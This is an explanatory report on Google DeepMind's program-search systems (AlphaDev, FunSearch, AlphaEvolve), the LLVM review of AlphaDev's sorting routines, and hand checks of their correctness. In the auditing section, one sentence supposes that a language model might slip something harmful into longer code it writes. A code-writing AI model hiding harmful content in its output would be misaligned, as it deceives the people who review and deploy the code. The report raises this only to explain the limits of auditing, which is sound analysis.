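# Discovered programs as auditable outputs: AlphaDev, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

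## What is a discovered program, and what would it mean to audit one?

AlphaDev, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are Google DeepMind systems that search for computer programs. In each, a neural network proposes code, a computer runs and scores it, and the search continues from the code that scored well. A *discovered program* is source or assembly code that such a search has found and kept for its score. People can read, test and run it without the network that proposed it.

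In most machine learning, the trained network is the product. Suppose an engineer trains a network to assign computing jobs to machines. The network chooses a machine for each job by combining a description of the job with millions of numbers, called weights, that were adjusted during training. The engineer can print out every weight and still have little idea what the network will do with an unusual job until they try it.

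In a search for programs, the network produces candidate programs and is not used after the search ends. The result might be thirty lines of Python with no weights. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) counted this as a practical advantage in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, the paper that introduced FunSearch. They wrote that code in a standard language is easier to deploy than a neural network, because networks typically need specialised hardware and "verifying design specifications is notoriously hard" for them.

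### Searcher, evaluator and program: a toy example

The *searcher* is the trained network plus the surrounding procedure that proposes programs. The *evaluator* is fixed code that runs and scores each proposal. The finished program contains neither the searcher nor the evaluator.

Bin packing is a convenient example. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin of capacity 10 before the next one appears. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. A fixed outer program always keeps one empty bin available. For each item, it calls a *priority function* that gives each bin a number, then puts the item in the bin with the highest number (the oldest bin, if several tie). The search may change only the priority function. Romera-Paredes and colleagues set up FunSearch's bin-packing runs in much this way.

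The search starts from best fit, an old rule of thumb that puts each item where it leaves the least space. The evaluator tries it on the items 6, 3, 4, 7. Best fit drops the 3 in with the 6, which leaves a useless gap of 1, and ends up needing three bins. The searcher, a language model in this case, now receives the best-fit function with a request for something better, and returns ten lines:

```python
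def priority(item, room):
    gap = room - item
    if gap < 0:
        return 0    # the item does not fit
    elif gap == 0:
        return 3    # exact fit
    elif gap >= 3:
        return 2    # leaves room for another item
    else:
        return 1    # leaves a gap too small to use
```

On the same four items, the new function puts the 3 in its own bin. The 4 then joins the 6, the 7 joins the 3, and the packing fills two bins exactly. This beats best fit, so the function goes into a pool of good programs that the procedure uses to build its next request to the model. If the function had crashed or overfilled a bin, the evaluator would have discarded it. FunSearch's published results took on the order of a million samples from the language model. At the end, somebody takes the highest-scoring function from the pool, and that function is the discovered program.

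People still decide what counts as good. In *AlphaEvolve*, the white paper on the third system, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe a human who defines "What?" and a system that works out "How?". In the toy example, the "what" is only that the program should use few bins on one sequence of four items.

### The three systems

In June 2023, *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) introduced AlphaDev, which uses a network trained by trial and reward to build a program one instruction at a time, as if playing a single-player game. It writes assembly code for x86 processors, a low-level language one step above binary machine code. For sorting three numbers, AlphaDev found a routine of 17 instructions, while the human benchmark had 18.

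FunSearch followed in December 2023. It pairs an evolutionary procedure with Codey, a large language model for code that the team used without extra training on the problems. The output is a Python program. Its best-known result concerns cap sets, which are sets of points on a grid with three values per coordinate, with no three points on a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a program that builds a cap set of 512 points, larger than any previously known.

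AlphaEvolve appeared in May 2025. It used two of Google's Gemini language models, a fast one to produce many ideas and a stronger one to produce occasional better ones. It can rewrite whole files, up to hundreds of lines, in any programming language, whereas FunSearch evolved a single Python function of ten or twenty lines. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve led to a procedure for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 scalar multiplications. The mathematician Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied recursively, needs 49. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a core component of the company's infrastructure.

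These results are different kinds of object, so auditing them means checking different things. People use AlphaDev's sorting routine directly. FunSearch's cap-set program builds a set of 512 points, which a sceptic can check without reading the program by testing all 22 million or so triples. For the matrix result, the discovered program is a search procedure, and the valuable output is the multiplication recipe it found, which anyone can verify by algebra. In other cases, the final system still includes a trained network. In one of the 2026 applications, AlphaEvolve helped such a network find workable solutions to a power-grid problem in over 88% of cases, up from 14%. An auditor who read AlphaEvolve's code there would still need to assess the network.

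### Four questions for an auditor

The easiest question in an audit is whether the program is correct on the tested inputs. The evaluator checks this during the search, and programs that fail score badly or are discarded. The strength of this evidence depends on the tests. When Mankowitz and colleagues applied AlphaDev to VarInt, a routine that decodes integers stored in a compact format, they checked correctness on 80 inputs chosen to cover common uses.

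Passing a set of tests does not usually show that a program is correct on *all* inputs, though for very small programs it can. For the three-number sort, *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* (Mankowitz and Michi, 2023) describes a test set with every combination of three elements. A routine that only compares and moves values responds to their order and not their size, so testing every possible ordering, including ties, amounts to testing every input. The eighty VarInt test inputs do not provide this guarantee. Mathematics requires full correctness, and Google Research's *AI as a research partner* allows it to be established either by a proof that a computer can confirm without human involvement or by an expert who certifies the result.

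The ten-line toy function shows why checking that a program is correct requires a *specification*, an exact statement of what the program must do. One possible specification is that no bin ever overflows. The function meets this on every input, and a careful reader can establish that in a minute. A bin without enough room scores 0, while the empty bin always has room for an item of size 10 or less and so scores at least 1. The highest-scoring bin therefore always has room. Another possible specification is that the function uses fewer bins than best fit. It did on 6, 3, 4, 7, but on 6, 3, 6, 3 it needs three bins and best fit needs two. If the 6s and 3s keep alternating, it continues to use 50% more bins than best fit. The evaluator never tested such a sequence, so the score does not reflect this failure.

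Another question is why the program works. The number 3 in the toy function makes sense if no item is smaller than 3, because a gap of 1 or 2 can then never be filled and is best avoided. This assumption is not written in the code. Someone who has worked it out, and not just seen the test score, knows to distrust the function when small items start arriving or when the large items that would fill the reserved bins never come.

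Finally, an auditor may ask whether whatever wrote the program can be trusted. The proof about overflowing bins holds no matter who or what wrote those ten lines, which is a large part of the appeal of checking code. But the proof can't show whether the language model is trustworthy, because a model that would put something harmful into a longer program, given the chance, could have written the same ten lines.

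### Readable, interpretable, auditable

People use these words loosely, and the disputes over discovered programs depend on the differences between them. A program is *readable* if a competent person can follow what each line does, which depends on the reader and the language. Few people can read AlphaDev's assembly code, and Mankowitz and Michi explain that the team translated the sorting routines into C++ to make them more usable.

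A program is *interpretable* if a person can say why it works and can correctly predict its behaviour on new inputs. The second condition comes from Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), whose paper *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* calls a method interpretable if "a user can correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". The paper is about ways to summarise large collections of data, and its definition is attractive because it can be measured. Jitkrittum (2017), in slides that share the paper's title, reproduces the account of its pilot study, in which four people had to assign a photograph of an animal to one of six groups, such as red fox or kit fox. They got 87.5% right, at 1.37 minutes a question, when shown typical and atypical examples of each group, and 56% right, at 1.86 minutes a question, when shown the raw collection of images. With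 only four participants, these figures are weak evidence, but the same method can be used for programs, by measuring how accurately and how quickly people predict what a program will do.

*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) puts the prediction half into mathematical form. Simplified to a program *f* that gives one definite output for each input, the condition is that the user has a mental model *m* for which

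$$m(\tau_{in}(x)) = \tau_{out}(f(x))$$

where the two τ's translate the program's inputs and outputs into terms the user thinks in. Translating the input and then predicting has to give the same answer as running the program and then translating its output. For the toy function a serviceable *m* is "fill a bin exactly if you can, otherwise leave at least 3".

*Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (2024) raises an awkward objection to the definition, which has a problem whether or not the user may use a tool. If she may, she can predict a neural network perfectly by running an identical copy, so every network counts as interpretable. If she may not, hardly any modern science counts as interpretable, because nobody gets far in science without instruments. The first problem is especially serious for discovered programs, because anyone can run them on a laptop. The prediction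 therefore has to come from understanding the program, and take less effort than executing it step by step. It seems fine for the user to have pencil, paper and a calculator, but not a second copy of the program.

What the user has to predict also matters. Anyone can look at the toy function and tell which bin the next item will go into, but it is much harder to predict how many bins it will use over ten thousand items, or whether it will beat best fit. In *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, Herrmann and Pallez (2025) hold discovered programs to the harder standard, asking whether somebody looking at FunSearch's bin-packing functions could have predicted that they would outperform best fit. They separate readability from interpretability, by which they mean understanding the motivation behind an algorithm's behaviour and being able to learn something new from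 it.

A program is *auditable* if an outsider can check stated properties of it from the program itself, without trusting whoever or whatever wrote it. Auditability is always relative to a property. The toy function is auditable for overflow, but it is auditable for economy only once someone specifies which sequences of items count. An auditor doesn't need to understand how the program was improved. One can run the three-number sort on every ordering and find that it never fails, without knowing how an instruction was saved.

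### The makers' claims

Romera-Paredes and colleagues claim that discovered programs "tend to be more interpretable than raw solutions", such as lists of vectors. One of FunSearch's constructions, a building block for large cap sets, has 237,984 vectors, while the program that generates it takes a few lines. By "interpretable" they mean that the programs are "clearly easier to read and understand compared to a list of numbers". This is a weaker requirement than Kim and colleagues set, and closer to what this report calls readable. But they also claim a benefit beyond readability. By studying the code for a related construction, they noticed a symmetry, restricted the search to symmetric solutions, and got better results.

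They also give two reasons to expect the code to be legible. FunSearch favours shorter programs when it picks examples to show the model. And a language model trained on human-written code tends to produce code with similar traits, unlike older methods that evolve programs by random mutation.

In the company's more expansive announcement, *FunSearch*, Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) wrote that the system "isn't a black box that merely generates solutions to problems", compared its output to a scientist showing the working, and said companies could easily inspect and deploy the code. They quoted Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and a co-author of the FunSearch paper, who said of its programs, "When I study them, I learn something".

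With AlphaEvolve, the claim is about operations rather than mathematics. The program is a scheduling rule for Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) credits it with the "interpretability, debuggability, predictability and ease of deployment" of human-readable code. The announcement makes a similar point about a change to a chip circuit, which AlphaEvolve proposed in Verilog, the language chip designers already use, so that engineers could work with it directly.

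The four advantages in the Borg claim concern the rule itself, not the Gemini models that wrote it. Interpretability lets an engineer understand why the rule works, and predictability lets them anticipate what it will do with jobs nobody has tried it on. Debuggability helps them find the line responsible when something goes wrong. Ease of deployment is convenient for Google but has little to do with auditing.

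## How did AlphaDev's sorting routines get into LLVM's standard library?

In April 2022, the open-source compiler project LLVM merged three small sorting routines discovered by AlphaDev into libc++, its version of the C++ standard library. They are used by `std::sort`, the function C++ programmers call to put a list in order. To sort a long list, `std::sort` cuts it into pieces and repeatedly calls routines that sort exactly three, four or five elements. Mankowitz and colleagues estimate that the new versions run trillions of times a day.

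Anyone can read the assembly code, the C++ version, the reviewers' comments and the later edits, which makes it possible to check by hand a discovered program that people use.

### A game with one instruction per move

An x86 processor sorts numbers by copying them from memory into registers (a handful of storage slots inside the processor), rearranging them, and copying them back. It does this almost entirely with three instructions: `mov` copies a value, `cmp` compares two values and records the result in a flag, and `cmov`, a conditional move, copies a value only if the flag has a particular setting.

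Mankowitz and colleagues call AlphaDev's single-player game AssemblyGame. At step *t* the state is a pair

$$S_t = \langle P_t, Z_t \rangle$$

where *P* is the program so far and *Z* is what the registers and memory contain after that program has run on a fixed set of test inputs. A move appends one legal instruction to the program. The game ends after a limited number of moves, and AlphaDev wins if it has a correct and fast program by then. One bad instruction can ruin everything that came before it, which makes the game hard to explore.

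The reward depends on correctness and speed. To check correctness, the evaluator runs the program on every test sequence and compares the results with the expected ones. Sort3 needs 13 test sequences: six orders of three different numbers, six in which two numbers are equal, and one in which all three are equal. Sort4 needs 75, sort5 needs 541 and sort7 needs 47,293.

The simplest way to reward speed is to penalise each extra instruction. This works for branchless code, which has no conditional jumps, so the processor executes every instruction in order whatever the input. When the team generated correct sort3 programs of various lengths and timed them, the correlation between length and running time was 1.00. Length is not a reliable measure of speed when the code has jumps, and for a routine that sorts up to five elements the correlation was −0.68. For routines with jumps, the evaluator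 therefore measured running time directly. Each measurement covered 10,000 random inputs, and the team took the fifth percentile of many measurements, on the assumption that interference from other processes can only make a program look slower.

AlphaDev chooses its moves much like AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for chess, shogi and Go. A neural network takes in the state and predicts which instructions are promising and how well the game is likely to go. AlphaDev predicts correctness and speed separately, so it has to time less than 0.002% of the programs it generates. A tree search then tries many continuations, at first following the network's suggestions and gradually shifting towards the branches with the best predicted outcome. AlphaDev picks its instruction with a probability proportional to how often the search visited it. Training then adjusts the network's suggestions to match those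 visit counts, so the next search starts from better guesses. Training took at most two days.

The team also limited the available moves with six rules. Two exclude illegal instructions, such as comparing two memory locations directly or using a register before anything is in it. The other four mostly remove programs that differ only trivially, by requiring AlphaDev to read memory locations in increasing order, allocate registers in increasing order, read and write each memory location only once, and never make two comparisons in a row. The 17-instruction sort3 listing in the paper's supplement doesn't fit these rules as stated, because it loads the third number twice and the first number last. Either the team applied the rules loosely or that program came from a different run.

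### Why the test sequences matter

A *sorting network* is a fixed sequence of compare-and-swap steps, called comparators, each of which puts two positions in order. A network that sorts every sequence of 0s and 1s will sort any input, a result known as the zero-one principle. Testing a four-element network therefore takes 16 tests instead of 75.

The shortcut fails for assembly programs. In their supplement, Mankowitz and colleagues give a counterexample, a 26-instruction program that sorts every sequence of four 0s and 1s but not 4, 3, 2, 1. Working through it by hand on that input gives 2, 2, 3, 4, with the 1 replaced by a second 2. A comparator can only exchange two values, but a conditional move overwrites one value with another, and the overwritten value is lost if there is no copy elsewhere. For sorts of six to eight elements, where full testing was too slow, the team proved that the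 shortcut is safe if conditional moves obey certain restrictions, and searched only among programs that obey them.

### What AlphaDev found

The human benchmarks for the fixed-length sorts were sorting networks written in branchless assembly. The benchmarks for the variable-length sorts, such as VarSort4, which sorts up to four elements, checked the input's length and jumped to the matching network.

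| Routine | Instructions, AlphaDev | Instructions, human | Running time, AlphaDev | Running time, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sort3 | 17 | 18 | | |
| sort4 | 28 | 28 | | |
| sort5 | 42 | 46 | | |
| VarSort3 | 21 | 33 | 236,498 | 246,040 |
| VarSort4 | 37 | 66 | 279,339 | 294,963 |
| VarSort5 | 63 | 115 | 312,079 | 331,198 |

The times are readings of the processor's cycle counter, and they come from separate runs in which AlphaDev optimised for time directly. The savings in time are about 4% to 6%, far smaller than the savings in length. In another test, on a competitive programming problem, AlphaDev replaced slow multiplications with additions and subtractions, which made its program faster than the human one but longer, at 29 instructions against 13.

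AlphaDev's version of VarSort4 sorts the first three elements immediately if there are more than two. If there is a fourth, a simplified routine inserts it, relying on the first three already being in order.

The team also ran a three-day brute-force search of sort3 programs and concluded that none had fewer than 17 instructions, but shorter ones have since been found.

Mankowitz and colleagues compared AlphaDev with an older search method that uses no neural network. The older method makes random edits to a program and mostly keeps the improvements. It never found a working sort when it started from nothing. When it started from a good human-designed sorting network, it matched AlphaDev's program lengths on sort3, sort4 and sort5, the three routines that reached LLVM, and used less computation. AlphaDev still did better on the variable-length routines.

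### The swap move and the copy move

A network for three values A, B and C can compare B with C, then A with C, then A with B. *Changing std::sort at Google’s Scale and Beyond* (2022), an engineer's account of reworking the function, counts the instructions. Each comparator takes four: a `cmp`, a `mov` to save a copy, and two `cmov`s to do the exchange. Loading and storing *n* values adds another 2*n*. With three values and three comparators, the total is 18. The same arithmetic gives 28 for sort4, which has five comparators, and 46 for sort5, which has nine.

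Write B and C for the values *after* the first comparator, so that B ≤ C. The remaining two comparators compute

- new A = min(A, B, C)
- new B = max(min(A, C), B)
- new C = max(A, C)

But B ≤ C means that C never matters to the minimum:

$$\min(A,B,C) = \min(A, \min(B,C)) = \min(A,B)$$

This is the *swap move*, which reduces eight instructions to seven. After the comparison of A with C, a temporary register holds min(A, C), while A's own register still holds the original A. An ordinary network then copies the temporary value into A's register for the last comparison. If the final answer is just min(A, B), the copy is unnecessary, because the original A can stay where it is and B overwrites it if B is smaller.

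The *copy move* is similar. It applies to a group of three comparators in a network for eight elements, which take in A, B, C and D and where the earlier steps ensure that D ≥ min(A, C). One of the outputs is max(B, min(A, C, D)). Since D is never smaller than min(A, C), it can drop out:

$$\min(A,C,D) = \min(\min(A,C), D) = \min(A,C)$$

That also saves one instruction. The team used a variant of AlphaDev to save three instructions on sort6, two on sort7 and one on sort8. None of these changes, including the copy move, went into libc++, because it has no sort6, sort7 or sort8 routines.

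*Changing std::sort at Google’s Scale and Beyond* also explains why sort4 didn't improve. The swap move needs a comparator pair whose last two inputs are already in order, and no optimal network for four elements contains one. Networks for five elements can contain up to three, which reduces the instruction count from 46 to 43.

### Translation into C++

libc++ is written in C++ and has to run on many kinds of processor, so nobody could simply paste in x86 assembly. Mankowitz and colleagues "reverse engineered" the routines into C++ by hand. For sort5 they used a 43-instruction program that AlphaDev had also found, and not the 42-instruction one, because it made for more efficient C++.

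The C++ differs from the published assembly. The 17-instruction listing ends by comparing A with B, while the C++ ends by comparing min(A, C) with B. Both are correct, and AlphaDev found more than one program of that length, so the C++ may well follow another of them. Because of this difference, testing the published assembly doesn't verify the code in the library.

The paper reports improvements of up to 70% for lists of five elements and about 1.7% for lists of more than 250,000. The supplement breaks these down by processor. For 32-bit unsigned integers, the running time changed as follows.

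| Elements | Intel Skylake | ARMv8 | AMD Zen 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −55.2% | −51.0% | −60.2% |
| 4 | −63.9% | −57.5% | −69.9% |
| 5 | −70.9% | −61.0% | −69.7% |
| 262,144 | −1.0% | −1.7% | no significant change |

The 1.7% figure is the ARM result. Mankowitz and colleagues tested three number types on three processors, and sorting the longest lists ranged from 2.8% faster to 1.2% slower. The slowdown was for floating-point numbers on Skylake, where sorting 16-element lists also took 2% longer. The main paper nevertheless includes floats and Skylake among the improvements.

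The 70% figure and the headline about beating human sorting algorithms have different baselines. The headline refers to AlphaDev's 17 instructions against 18 for a branchless sorting network, while the 70% is measured against the old libc++ code, which was full of `if` statements. A processor predicts which way each `if` will go and loses time when the prediction is wrong, as it often is on random data. Mankowitz and colleagues attribute the gains to both the branchless code and the swap move.

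The table shows roughly how much each change contributed. The merged sort4 contains no swap move. It is a plain five-comparator network of a kind known for decades, yet it sped up more than sort3 on all three processors. Nearly all of the benefit must therefore come from removing the branches. *Changing std::sort at Google's Scale and Beyond* likewise explains that deleting the `mov` leaves the processor slightly less to decode, but that processors overlap such copies with other work so well that "you are not likely to see anything in the benchmarks".

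### The review, January to April 2022

Marco Gelmi, one of the AlphaDev paper's lead authors, submitted the code on 24 January 2022 as patch D118029, *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5* (Gelmi, 2022). Reviewers knew from the second sentence of its description that the functions "have been generated using Reinforcement Learning", and the permanent commit message includes the same sentence. The description did not name AlphaDev or explain how the search worked, and the paper was published more than a year later.

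Two reviewers replied on 26 January. Nikolas Klauser (2022) asked whether the compiler was producing conditional moves, noted poor benchmark results for four elements, and said he hadn't yet looked closely at the logic. A few minutes later, Arthur O'Dwyer (2022) showed little concern about the four-element results and said he had "just glanced briefly" at the code.

The review lasted almost eleven weeks. That remark came on the third day, and O'Dwyer returned with much more detailed comments. On 10 February he noticed that the new helper functions made unnecessary copies of the *comparator*, the function a programmer can supply to define what "less than" means. libc++ already had a test that should have caught this, so he asked Gelmi to find out why it was passing and to extend it. The next day he suggested testing lists of exactly three, four and five elements, since those lengths now took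 a different path through the code. He also worried that the new code might be slow on exotic data structures, where even reading an element can be slow.

By then Klauser had approved the patch but could see no way to force Clang, LLVM's C++ compiler, to emit conditional moves, and asked a libc++ maintainer, Louis Dionne, to look as well. When Gelmi tried the routines on a slightly more complicated data type, they were up to 14% slower on ARM, apparently because the compiler had stopped generating conditional moves.

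Dionne (2022) replied on 23 March that he was still trying to understand all the implications. He asked for tests on other kinds of list and on elements that aren't plain numbers, and remarked that the existing tests of `std::sort` "might be lacking quite a bit". He also identified the main trade-off, which is that the branchless routines avoid wrong guesses by always making every comparison, so on average they make more comparisons than the old code. If a programmer supplies a slow comparator, the new version is slower, as Gelmi had already said he was fairly sure would happen. Dionne suggested using the new code only with trivial comparators.

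Gelmi did this, and on 6 April Dionne accepted the patch, calling it "a no-brainer" now that it applied only where they knew it would help. He also welcomed two new checks in the tests. One confirms that the output is sorted, and the other that it is a permutation of the input, with no element lost or duplicated. After a final round of style fixes, Klauser committed the code on 8 April.

The review comments were mostly about performance, C++ conventions and test coverage, as they might have been for a human contributor's patch. The reviewers changed the patch most by narrowing the conditions under which the code runs. AlphaDev's search could not have discovered this restriction, because it scored programs on lists of plain integers and never tested them with a slow comparator.

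### Checking sort3 by hand

The present version of sort3 in LLVM's code has two steps. The first, `__cond_swap`, is an ordinary comparator that puts the second and third elements in order. The second, `__partially_sorted_swap`, contains the swap move. With the C++ machinery stripped away and the elements named x, y and z, it does this:

```python
# on entry, z is not less than y
r1  = z < x
tmp = z if r1 else x      # the smaller of x and z
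z   = x if r1 else z      # the larger of x and z
r2  = tmp < y
x   = x if r2 else y
y   = y if r2 else tmp
```

Only the order of the three numbers matters, so there are 13 inputs to check. The first step reduces them to eight arrangements.

| Inputs | After the first step | r1: z < x? | tmp | r2: tmp < y? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 2 3 and 1 3 2 | 1 2 3 | no | 1 | yes | 1 2 3 |
| 2 1 3 and 2 3 1 | 2 1 3 | no | 2 | no | 1 2 3 |
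| 3 1 2 and 3 2 1 | 3 1 2 | yes | 2 | no | 1 2 3 |
| 1 1 2 and 1 2 1 | 1 1 2 | no | 1 | no | 1 1 2 |
| 2 1 1 | 2 1 1 | yes | 1 | no | 1 1 2 |
| 1 2 2 | 1 2 2 | no | 1 | yes | 1 2 2 |
| 2 1 2 and 2 2 1 | 2 1 2 | no | 2 | no | 1 2 2 |
| 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 | no | 1 | no | 1 1 1 |

Every output is correct. The code is safe because no row of the table has two yeses. If both answers were yes, tmp would hold z, and z's place would already hold x. The last two lines would leave x and y unchanged, so the result would be x, y, x. The original z would be lost, as the 1 was in the 26-instruction program above.

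Two yes answers would require z to be less than both x and y, but the first step made sure that z is not less than y, so this can't happen. In the three remaining cases, the code outputs x, y, z; y, x, z; or y, z, x. Each output contains all three elements, and the answers to the two questions show that they are in order.

A small edit could break the routine, though. Changing `tmp < y` to `tmp <= y`, which looks harmless in a sorting function, would make it return 2 1 2 for the input 2 1 1, because both comparisons would be true. The other 12 of the 13 inputs would still come out right, so tests that used only distinct numbers would all pass.

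The special floating-point value "not a number", which results from operations like dividing zero by zero, breaks the rules that C++ sets for sorting because every less-than comparison with it is false. C++ therefore doesn't specify what `std::sort` does with it. The argument about lost elements still holds, because it requires only that z < y and y < z are never both true. So sort3 may put this value in an odd place, but it won't delete anything.

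The same reasoning covers sort5, which in the current code reads, by position:

1. comparator on 1 and 2
2. comparator on 4 and 5
3. partially sorted swap on 3, 4 and 5
4. comparator on 2 and 5
5. partially sorted swap on 1, 3 and 4
6. partially sorted swap on 2, 3 and 4

Each partially sorted swap needs its last two positions to be in order already. Line 2 does this for line 3, line 3 leaves positions 3 and 4 in order for line 5, and line 5 does the same for line 6, so no element can get lost. After line 4, position 5 holds the largest element, and positions 1 to 4 hold a, b, c and d, with c ≤ d. Either a ≤ b still holds from line 1, or line 4 has moved the old fifth element into position 2, in which case b ≥ d. Line 5 puts the smallest of a, c and d in position 1, and in both cases that element is no bigger than b. Line 6 then sorts positions 2, 3 and 4, which puts the whole list in order.

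Sort4 consists of five calls to the ordinary comparator, which can only exchange elements, so any textbook treatment of sorting networks applies to it.

The comment above sort3 misdescribes the branchless version in two ways, though neither affects the sorted output. It describes the routine as "stable", meaning that equal elements keep their original order, with two to three comparisons. That description fits the older branching version, which the file keeps for other data types under the same comment. The branchless version always makes three comparisons, and its first step swaps equal elements. With plain numbers the swap is undetectable, except in unusual cases such as positive and negative zero.

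The other concerns a true-or-false value that the helper functions now return, apparently to report whether anything moved. `__partially_sorted_swap` returns true unless r1 and r2 are both true, which never happens, so it always returns true. As a result, the branchless sort3 reports a change even for 1 2 3, where the branching version correctly reports none. AlphaDev didn't introduce this error. The function returned nothing in Gelmi's merged patch, so the return value must have been added later.

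All of this concerns the C++ source, but the processor runs the compiler's output. As Klauser pointed out, nothing in the source forces the compiler to produce conditional moves or exactly 17 instructions. If it produces something else, the routine should still sort correctly, but it may not be as fast.

### What has happened to the code since

Maintainers have continued to edit these routines like any other code. On 27 August 2024, Klauser merged a cleanup of `std::sort`. According to LLVM's commit log, the cleanup replaced the patch's custom test for simple comparators with a more general mechanism and removed a layer of wrapper functions that Gelmi had added to choose between the branching and branchless versions.

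Three weeks later, Di Bella (2024), in *Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit*, reported that lists of 300 elements or fewer now took about 20% longer to sort. Klauser preferred to fix the problem without undoing the change, since the results were still correct. Another user posted an example that reproduced the slowdown. Kornienko (2024) reported a slowdown of 5% to 25%, depending on the platform. He also found that sorting lists of more than 5,000 elements had become 1.3 to 2 times faster, but said this did not matter to his team, whose production code sorts short lists. Dionne suggested reverting the change and splitting it into smaller pieces to find the cause, and reverted it on 20 September.

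The full change went back into LLVM on 30 October, with Dionne's approval. According to the commit log, it was worth having overall because it had also repaired an earlier slowdown on large inputs. The original AlphaDev patch had gained at most 3% on the longest lists. This cleanup, which nobody intended as an optimisation, changed the speed of `std::sort` on long lists by far more than that, in both directions, as it was added, removed and restored.

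As of May 2026, the AlphaDev-derived routines were still in LLVM's code, and the steps that move data in sort3, sort4 and sort5 were the same as in the 2022 patch. libc++ uses these routines only when the elements are plain numbers stored side by side in memory and the comparator is an ordinary "less than" or "greater than". Otherwise, it uses the branching versions.

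## How does FunSearch find constructions and heuristics?

FunSearch uses an off-the-shelf language model instead of training its own network, as AlphaDev does. It gives the model a program that is complete except for one function and repeatedly asks for better versions of that function. Its best-known results are on the cap set problem, whose smallest cases are easy to solve by hand.

### Small cap sets by hand

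Vectors with *n* coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, can be added coordinate by coordinate modulo 3, so that 1 + 2 = 0. A *cap set* is a collection of these vectors in which no three different ones add up to zero. This is the same as having no three points on a line, if lines may wrap around the edges of the grid. In any one coordinate, three digits add up to zero only if they are all equal or all different.

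In one dimension the vectors are 0, 1 and 2, which add up to zero, so a cap set has at most two of them. In two dimensions there are nine vectors, and 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set. None of these four contains a 2, so three of them could add up to zero only if they agreed in both coordinates, which would make them the same vector.

A cap set in this grid cannot have five points. The grid divides into three parallel lines, and a cap set has at most two points on each, so five points would have to split 2, 2, 1, with one point, P, alone on its line. Three other lines pass through P, and between them they contain the other four points, so one of these lines contains two of the four. Those two and P are three points on a line, which a cap set cannot contain.

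Using only 0s and 1s works in every dimension and gives 2ⁿ points. In three dimensions that means 8, but the maximum is 9. One way to get 9 is to take every vector (*a*, *b*, *c*) with *c* = *a*² + *b*² modulo 3:

000, 011, 021, 101, 112, 122, 201, 212, 222

The maximum is 20 in four dimensions, 45 in five and 112 in six. Nobody knows it for any higher dimension.

### Why search for a priority function?

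There are 6,561 vectors in eight dimensions. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate the search space at around 3 to the power of 1,600, far too large for brute force. If a language model wrote out a list of several hundred vectors, a single bad entry would make the whole list invalid.

FunSearch uses a fixed *skeleton* that calls a priority function on every vector and adds the one with the highest priority to the set. It then removes every vector that would complete a forbidden triple, and repeats until no vectors are left. If several vectors tie, it takes the first in dictionary order. The score is the size of the finished set.

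The search starts with a priority function that returns 0 for every vector. Because all the vectors tie, the skeleton goes through them in dictionary order and keeps exactly those made of 0s and 1s. It rejects any vector containing a 2 because that vector forms a forbidden triple with two earlier ones, one made by changing all its 2s to 0s and the other by changing them all to 1s. The starting score in eight dimensions is therefore 256.

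In three dimensions the starting score is 8, and this function, written here by hand, raises it to 9:

```python
def priority(el, n):
    a, b, c = el
    return 1 if c == (a*a + b*b) % 3 else 0
```

Whatever the priority function returns, the skeleton produces a valid cap set, so a bad function can only make the set small.

The other advantage is that a few lines of code can describe a very large, regular object. Romera-Paredes and colleagues connect this to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. They argue that most problems people care about have structured solutions, and that searching through short programs reaches those solutions more easily than searching through lists. Their function for nine dimensions, which they lightly edited for publication, computes five quantities from a vector, such as the number of nonzero entries among the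 first six. It reduces each quantity modulo 3 and adds the results with fixed weights. The skeleton then selects 1,082 of the 19,683 vectors as a cap set, equalling the record at the time.

A skeleton also restricts what the search can find. The cap-set function receives only a vector and the dimension, so its output can't depend on the vectors already in the set. Romera-Paredes and colleagues were surprised that such simple functions did so well, and allowing more complicated ones didn't improve their results.

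### One turn of the loop

FunSearch keeps its programs in ten separate populations, or *islands*. Each turn goes as follows.

1. FunSearch picks an island at random, and then two programs from it.
2. It puts them in a prompt, the lower-scoring one first, under the names `priority_v0` and `priority_v1`. The prompt ends with the first line of a function called `priority_v2`, which has no body yet.
3. Codey, the language model, writes the body. It does this four times for each prompt. Its weights are frozen, so it learns nothing from one prompt to the next except through the examples.
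4. An evaluator runs the skeleton with each new function in a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocks internet access and limits memory and time. For cap sets, the limits are 2 gigabytes and 30 seconds. FunSearch discards functions that crash, run out of time, give invalid results or simply call one of the earlier versions.
5. The surviving functions join the island that supplied the prompt.

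The team typically ran 15 copies of the model and about 150 evaluators at once.

To choose programs for a prompt, FunSearch first groups those on an island that have the same scores on every test input. It picks group *i*, with score *s*, with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

and then picks a program within the group, favouring shorter ones. The temperature *T* starts at 0.1 and falls towards zero as the island accumulates 30,000 programs, after which it returns to 0.1. If the score is the size of a cap set, a single extra vector makes a group at least e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely to be picked.

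Because FunSearch so strongly favors the highest-scoring programs, an island can easily get stuck producing variations on one idea. Separate islands allow different ideas to develop. Every four hours, FunSearch empties the five islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island.

### 512 points in eight dimensions

The previous record in eight dimensions was 496 points, which mathematicians had reached by combining cap sets from lower dimensions. FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points without any instructions for combining smaller sets. Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that only four of 140 runs reached 512.

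The same approach worked on some related problems. One is to find as many messages as possible that can never be confused with one another when sent over a noisy channel. For one standard version, based on a cycle of 11 symbols, FunSearch found 754 messages, compared with the previous best of 748.

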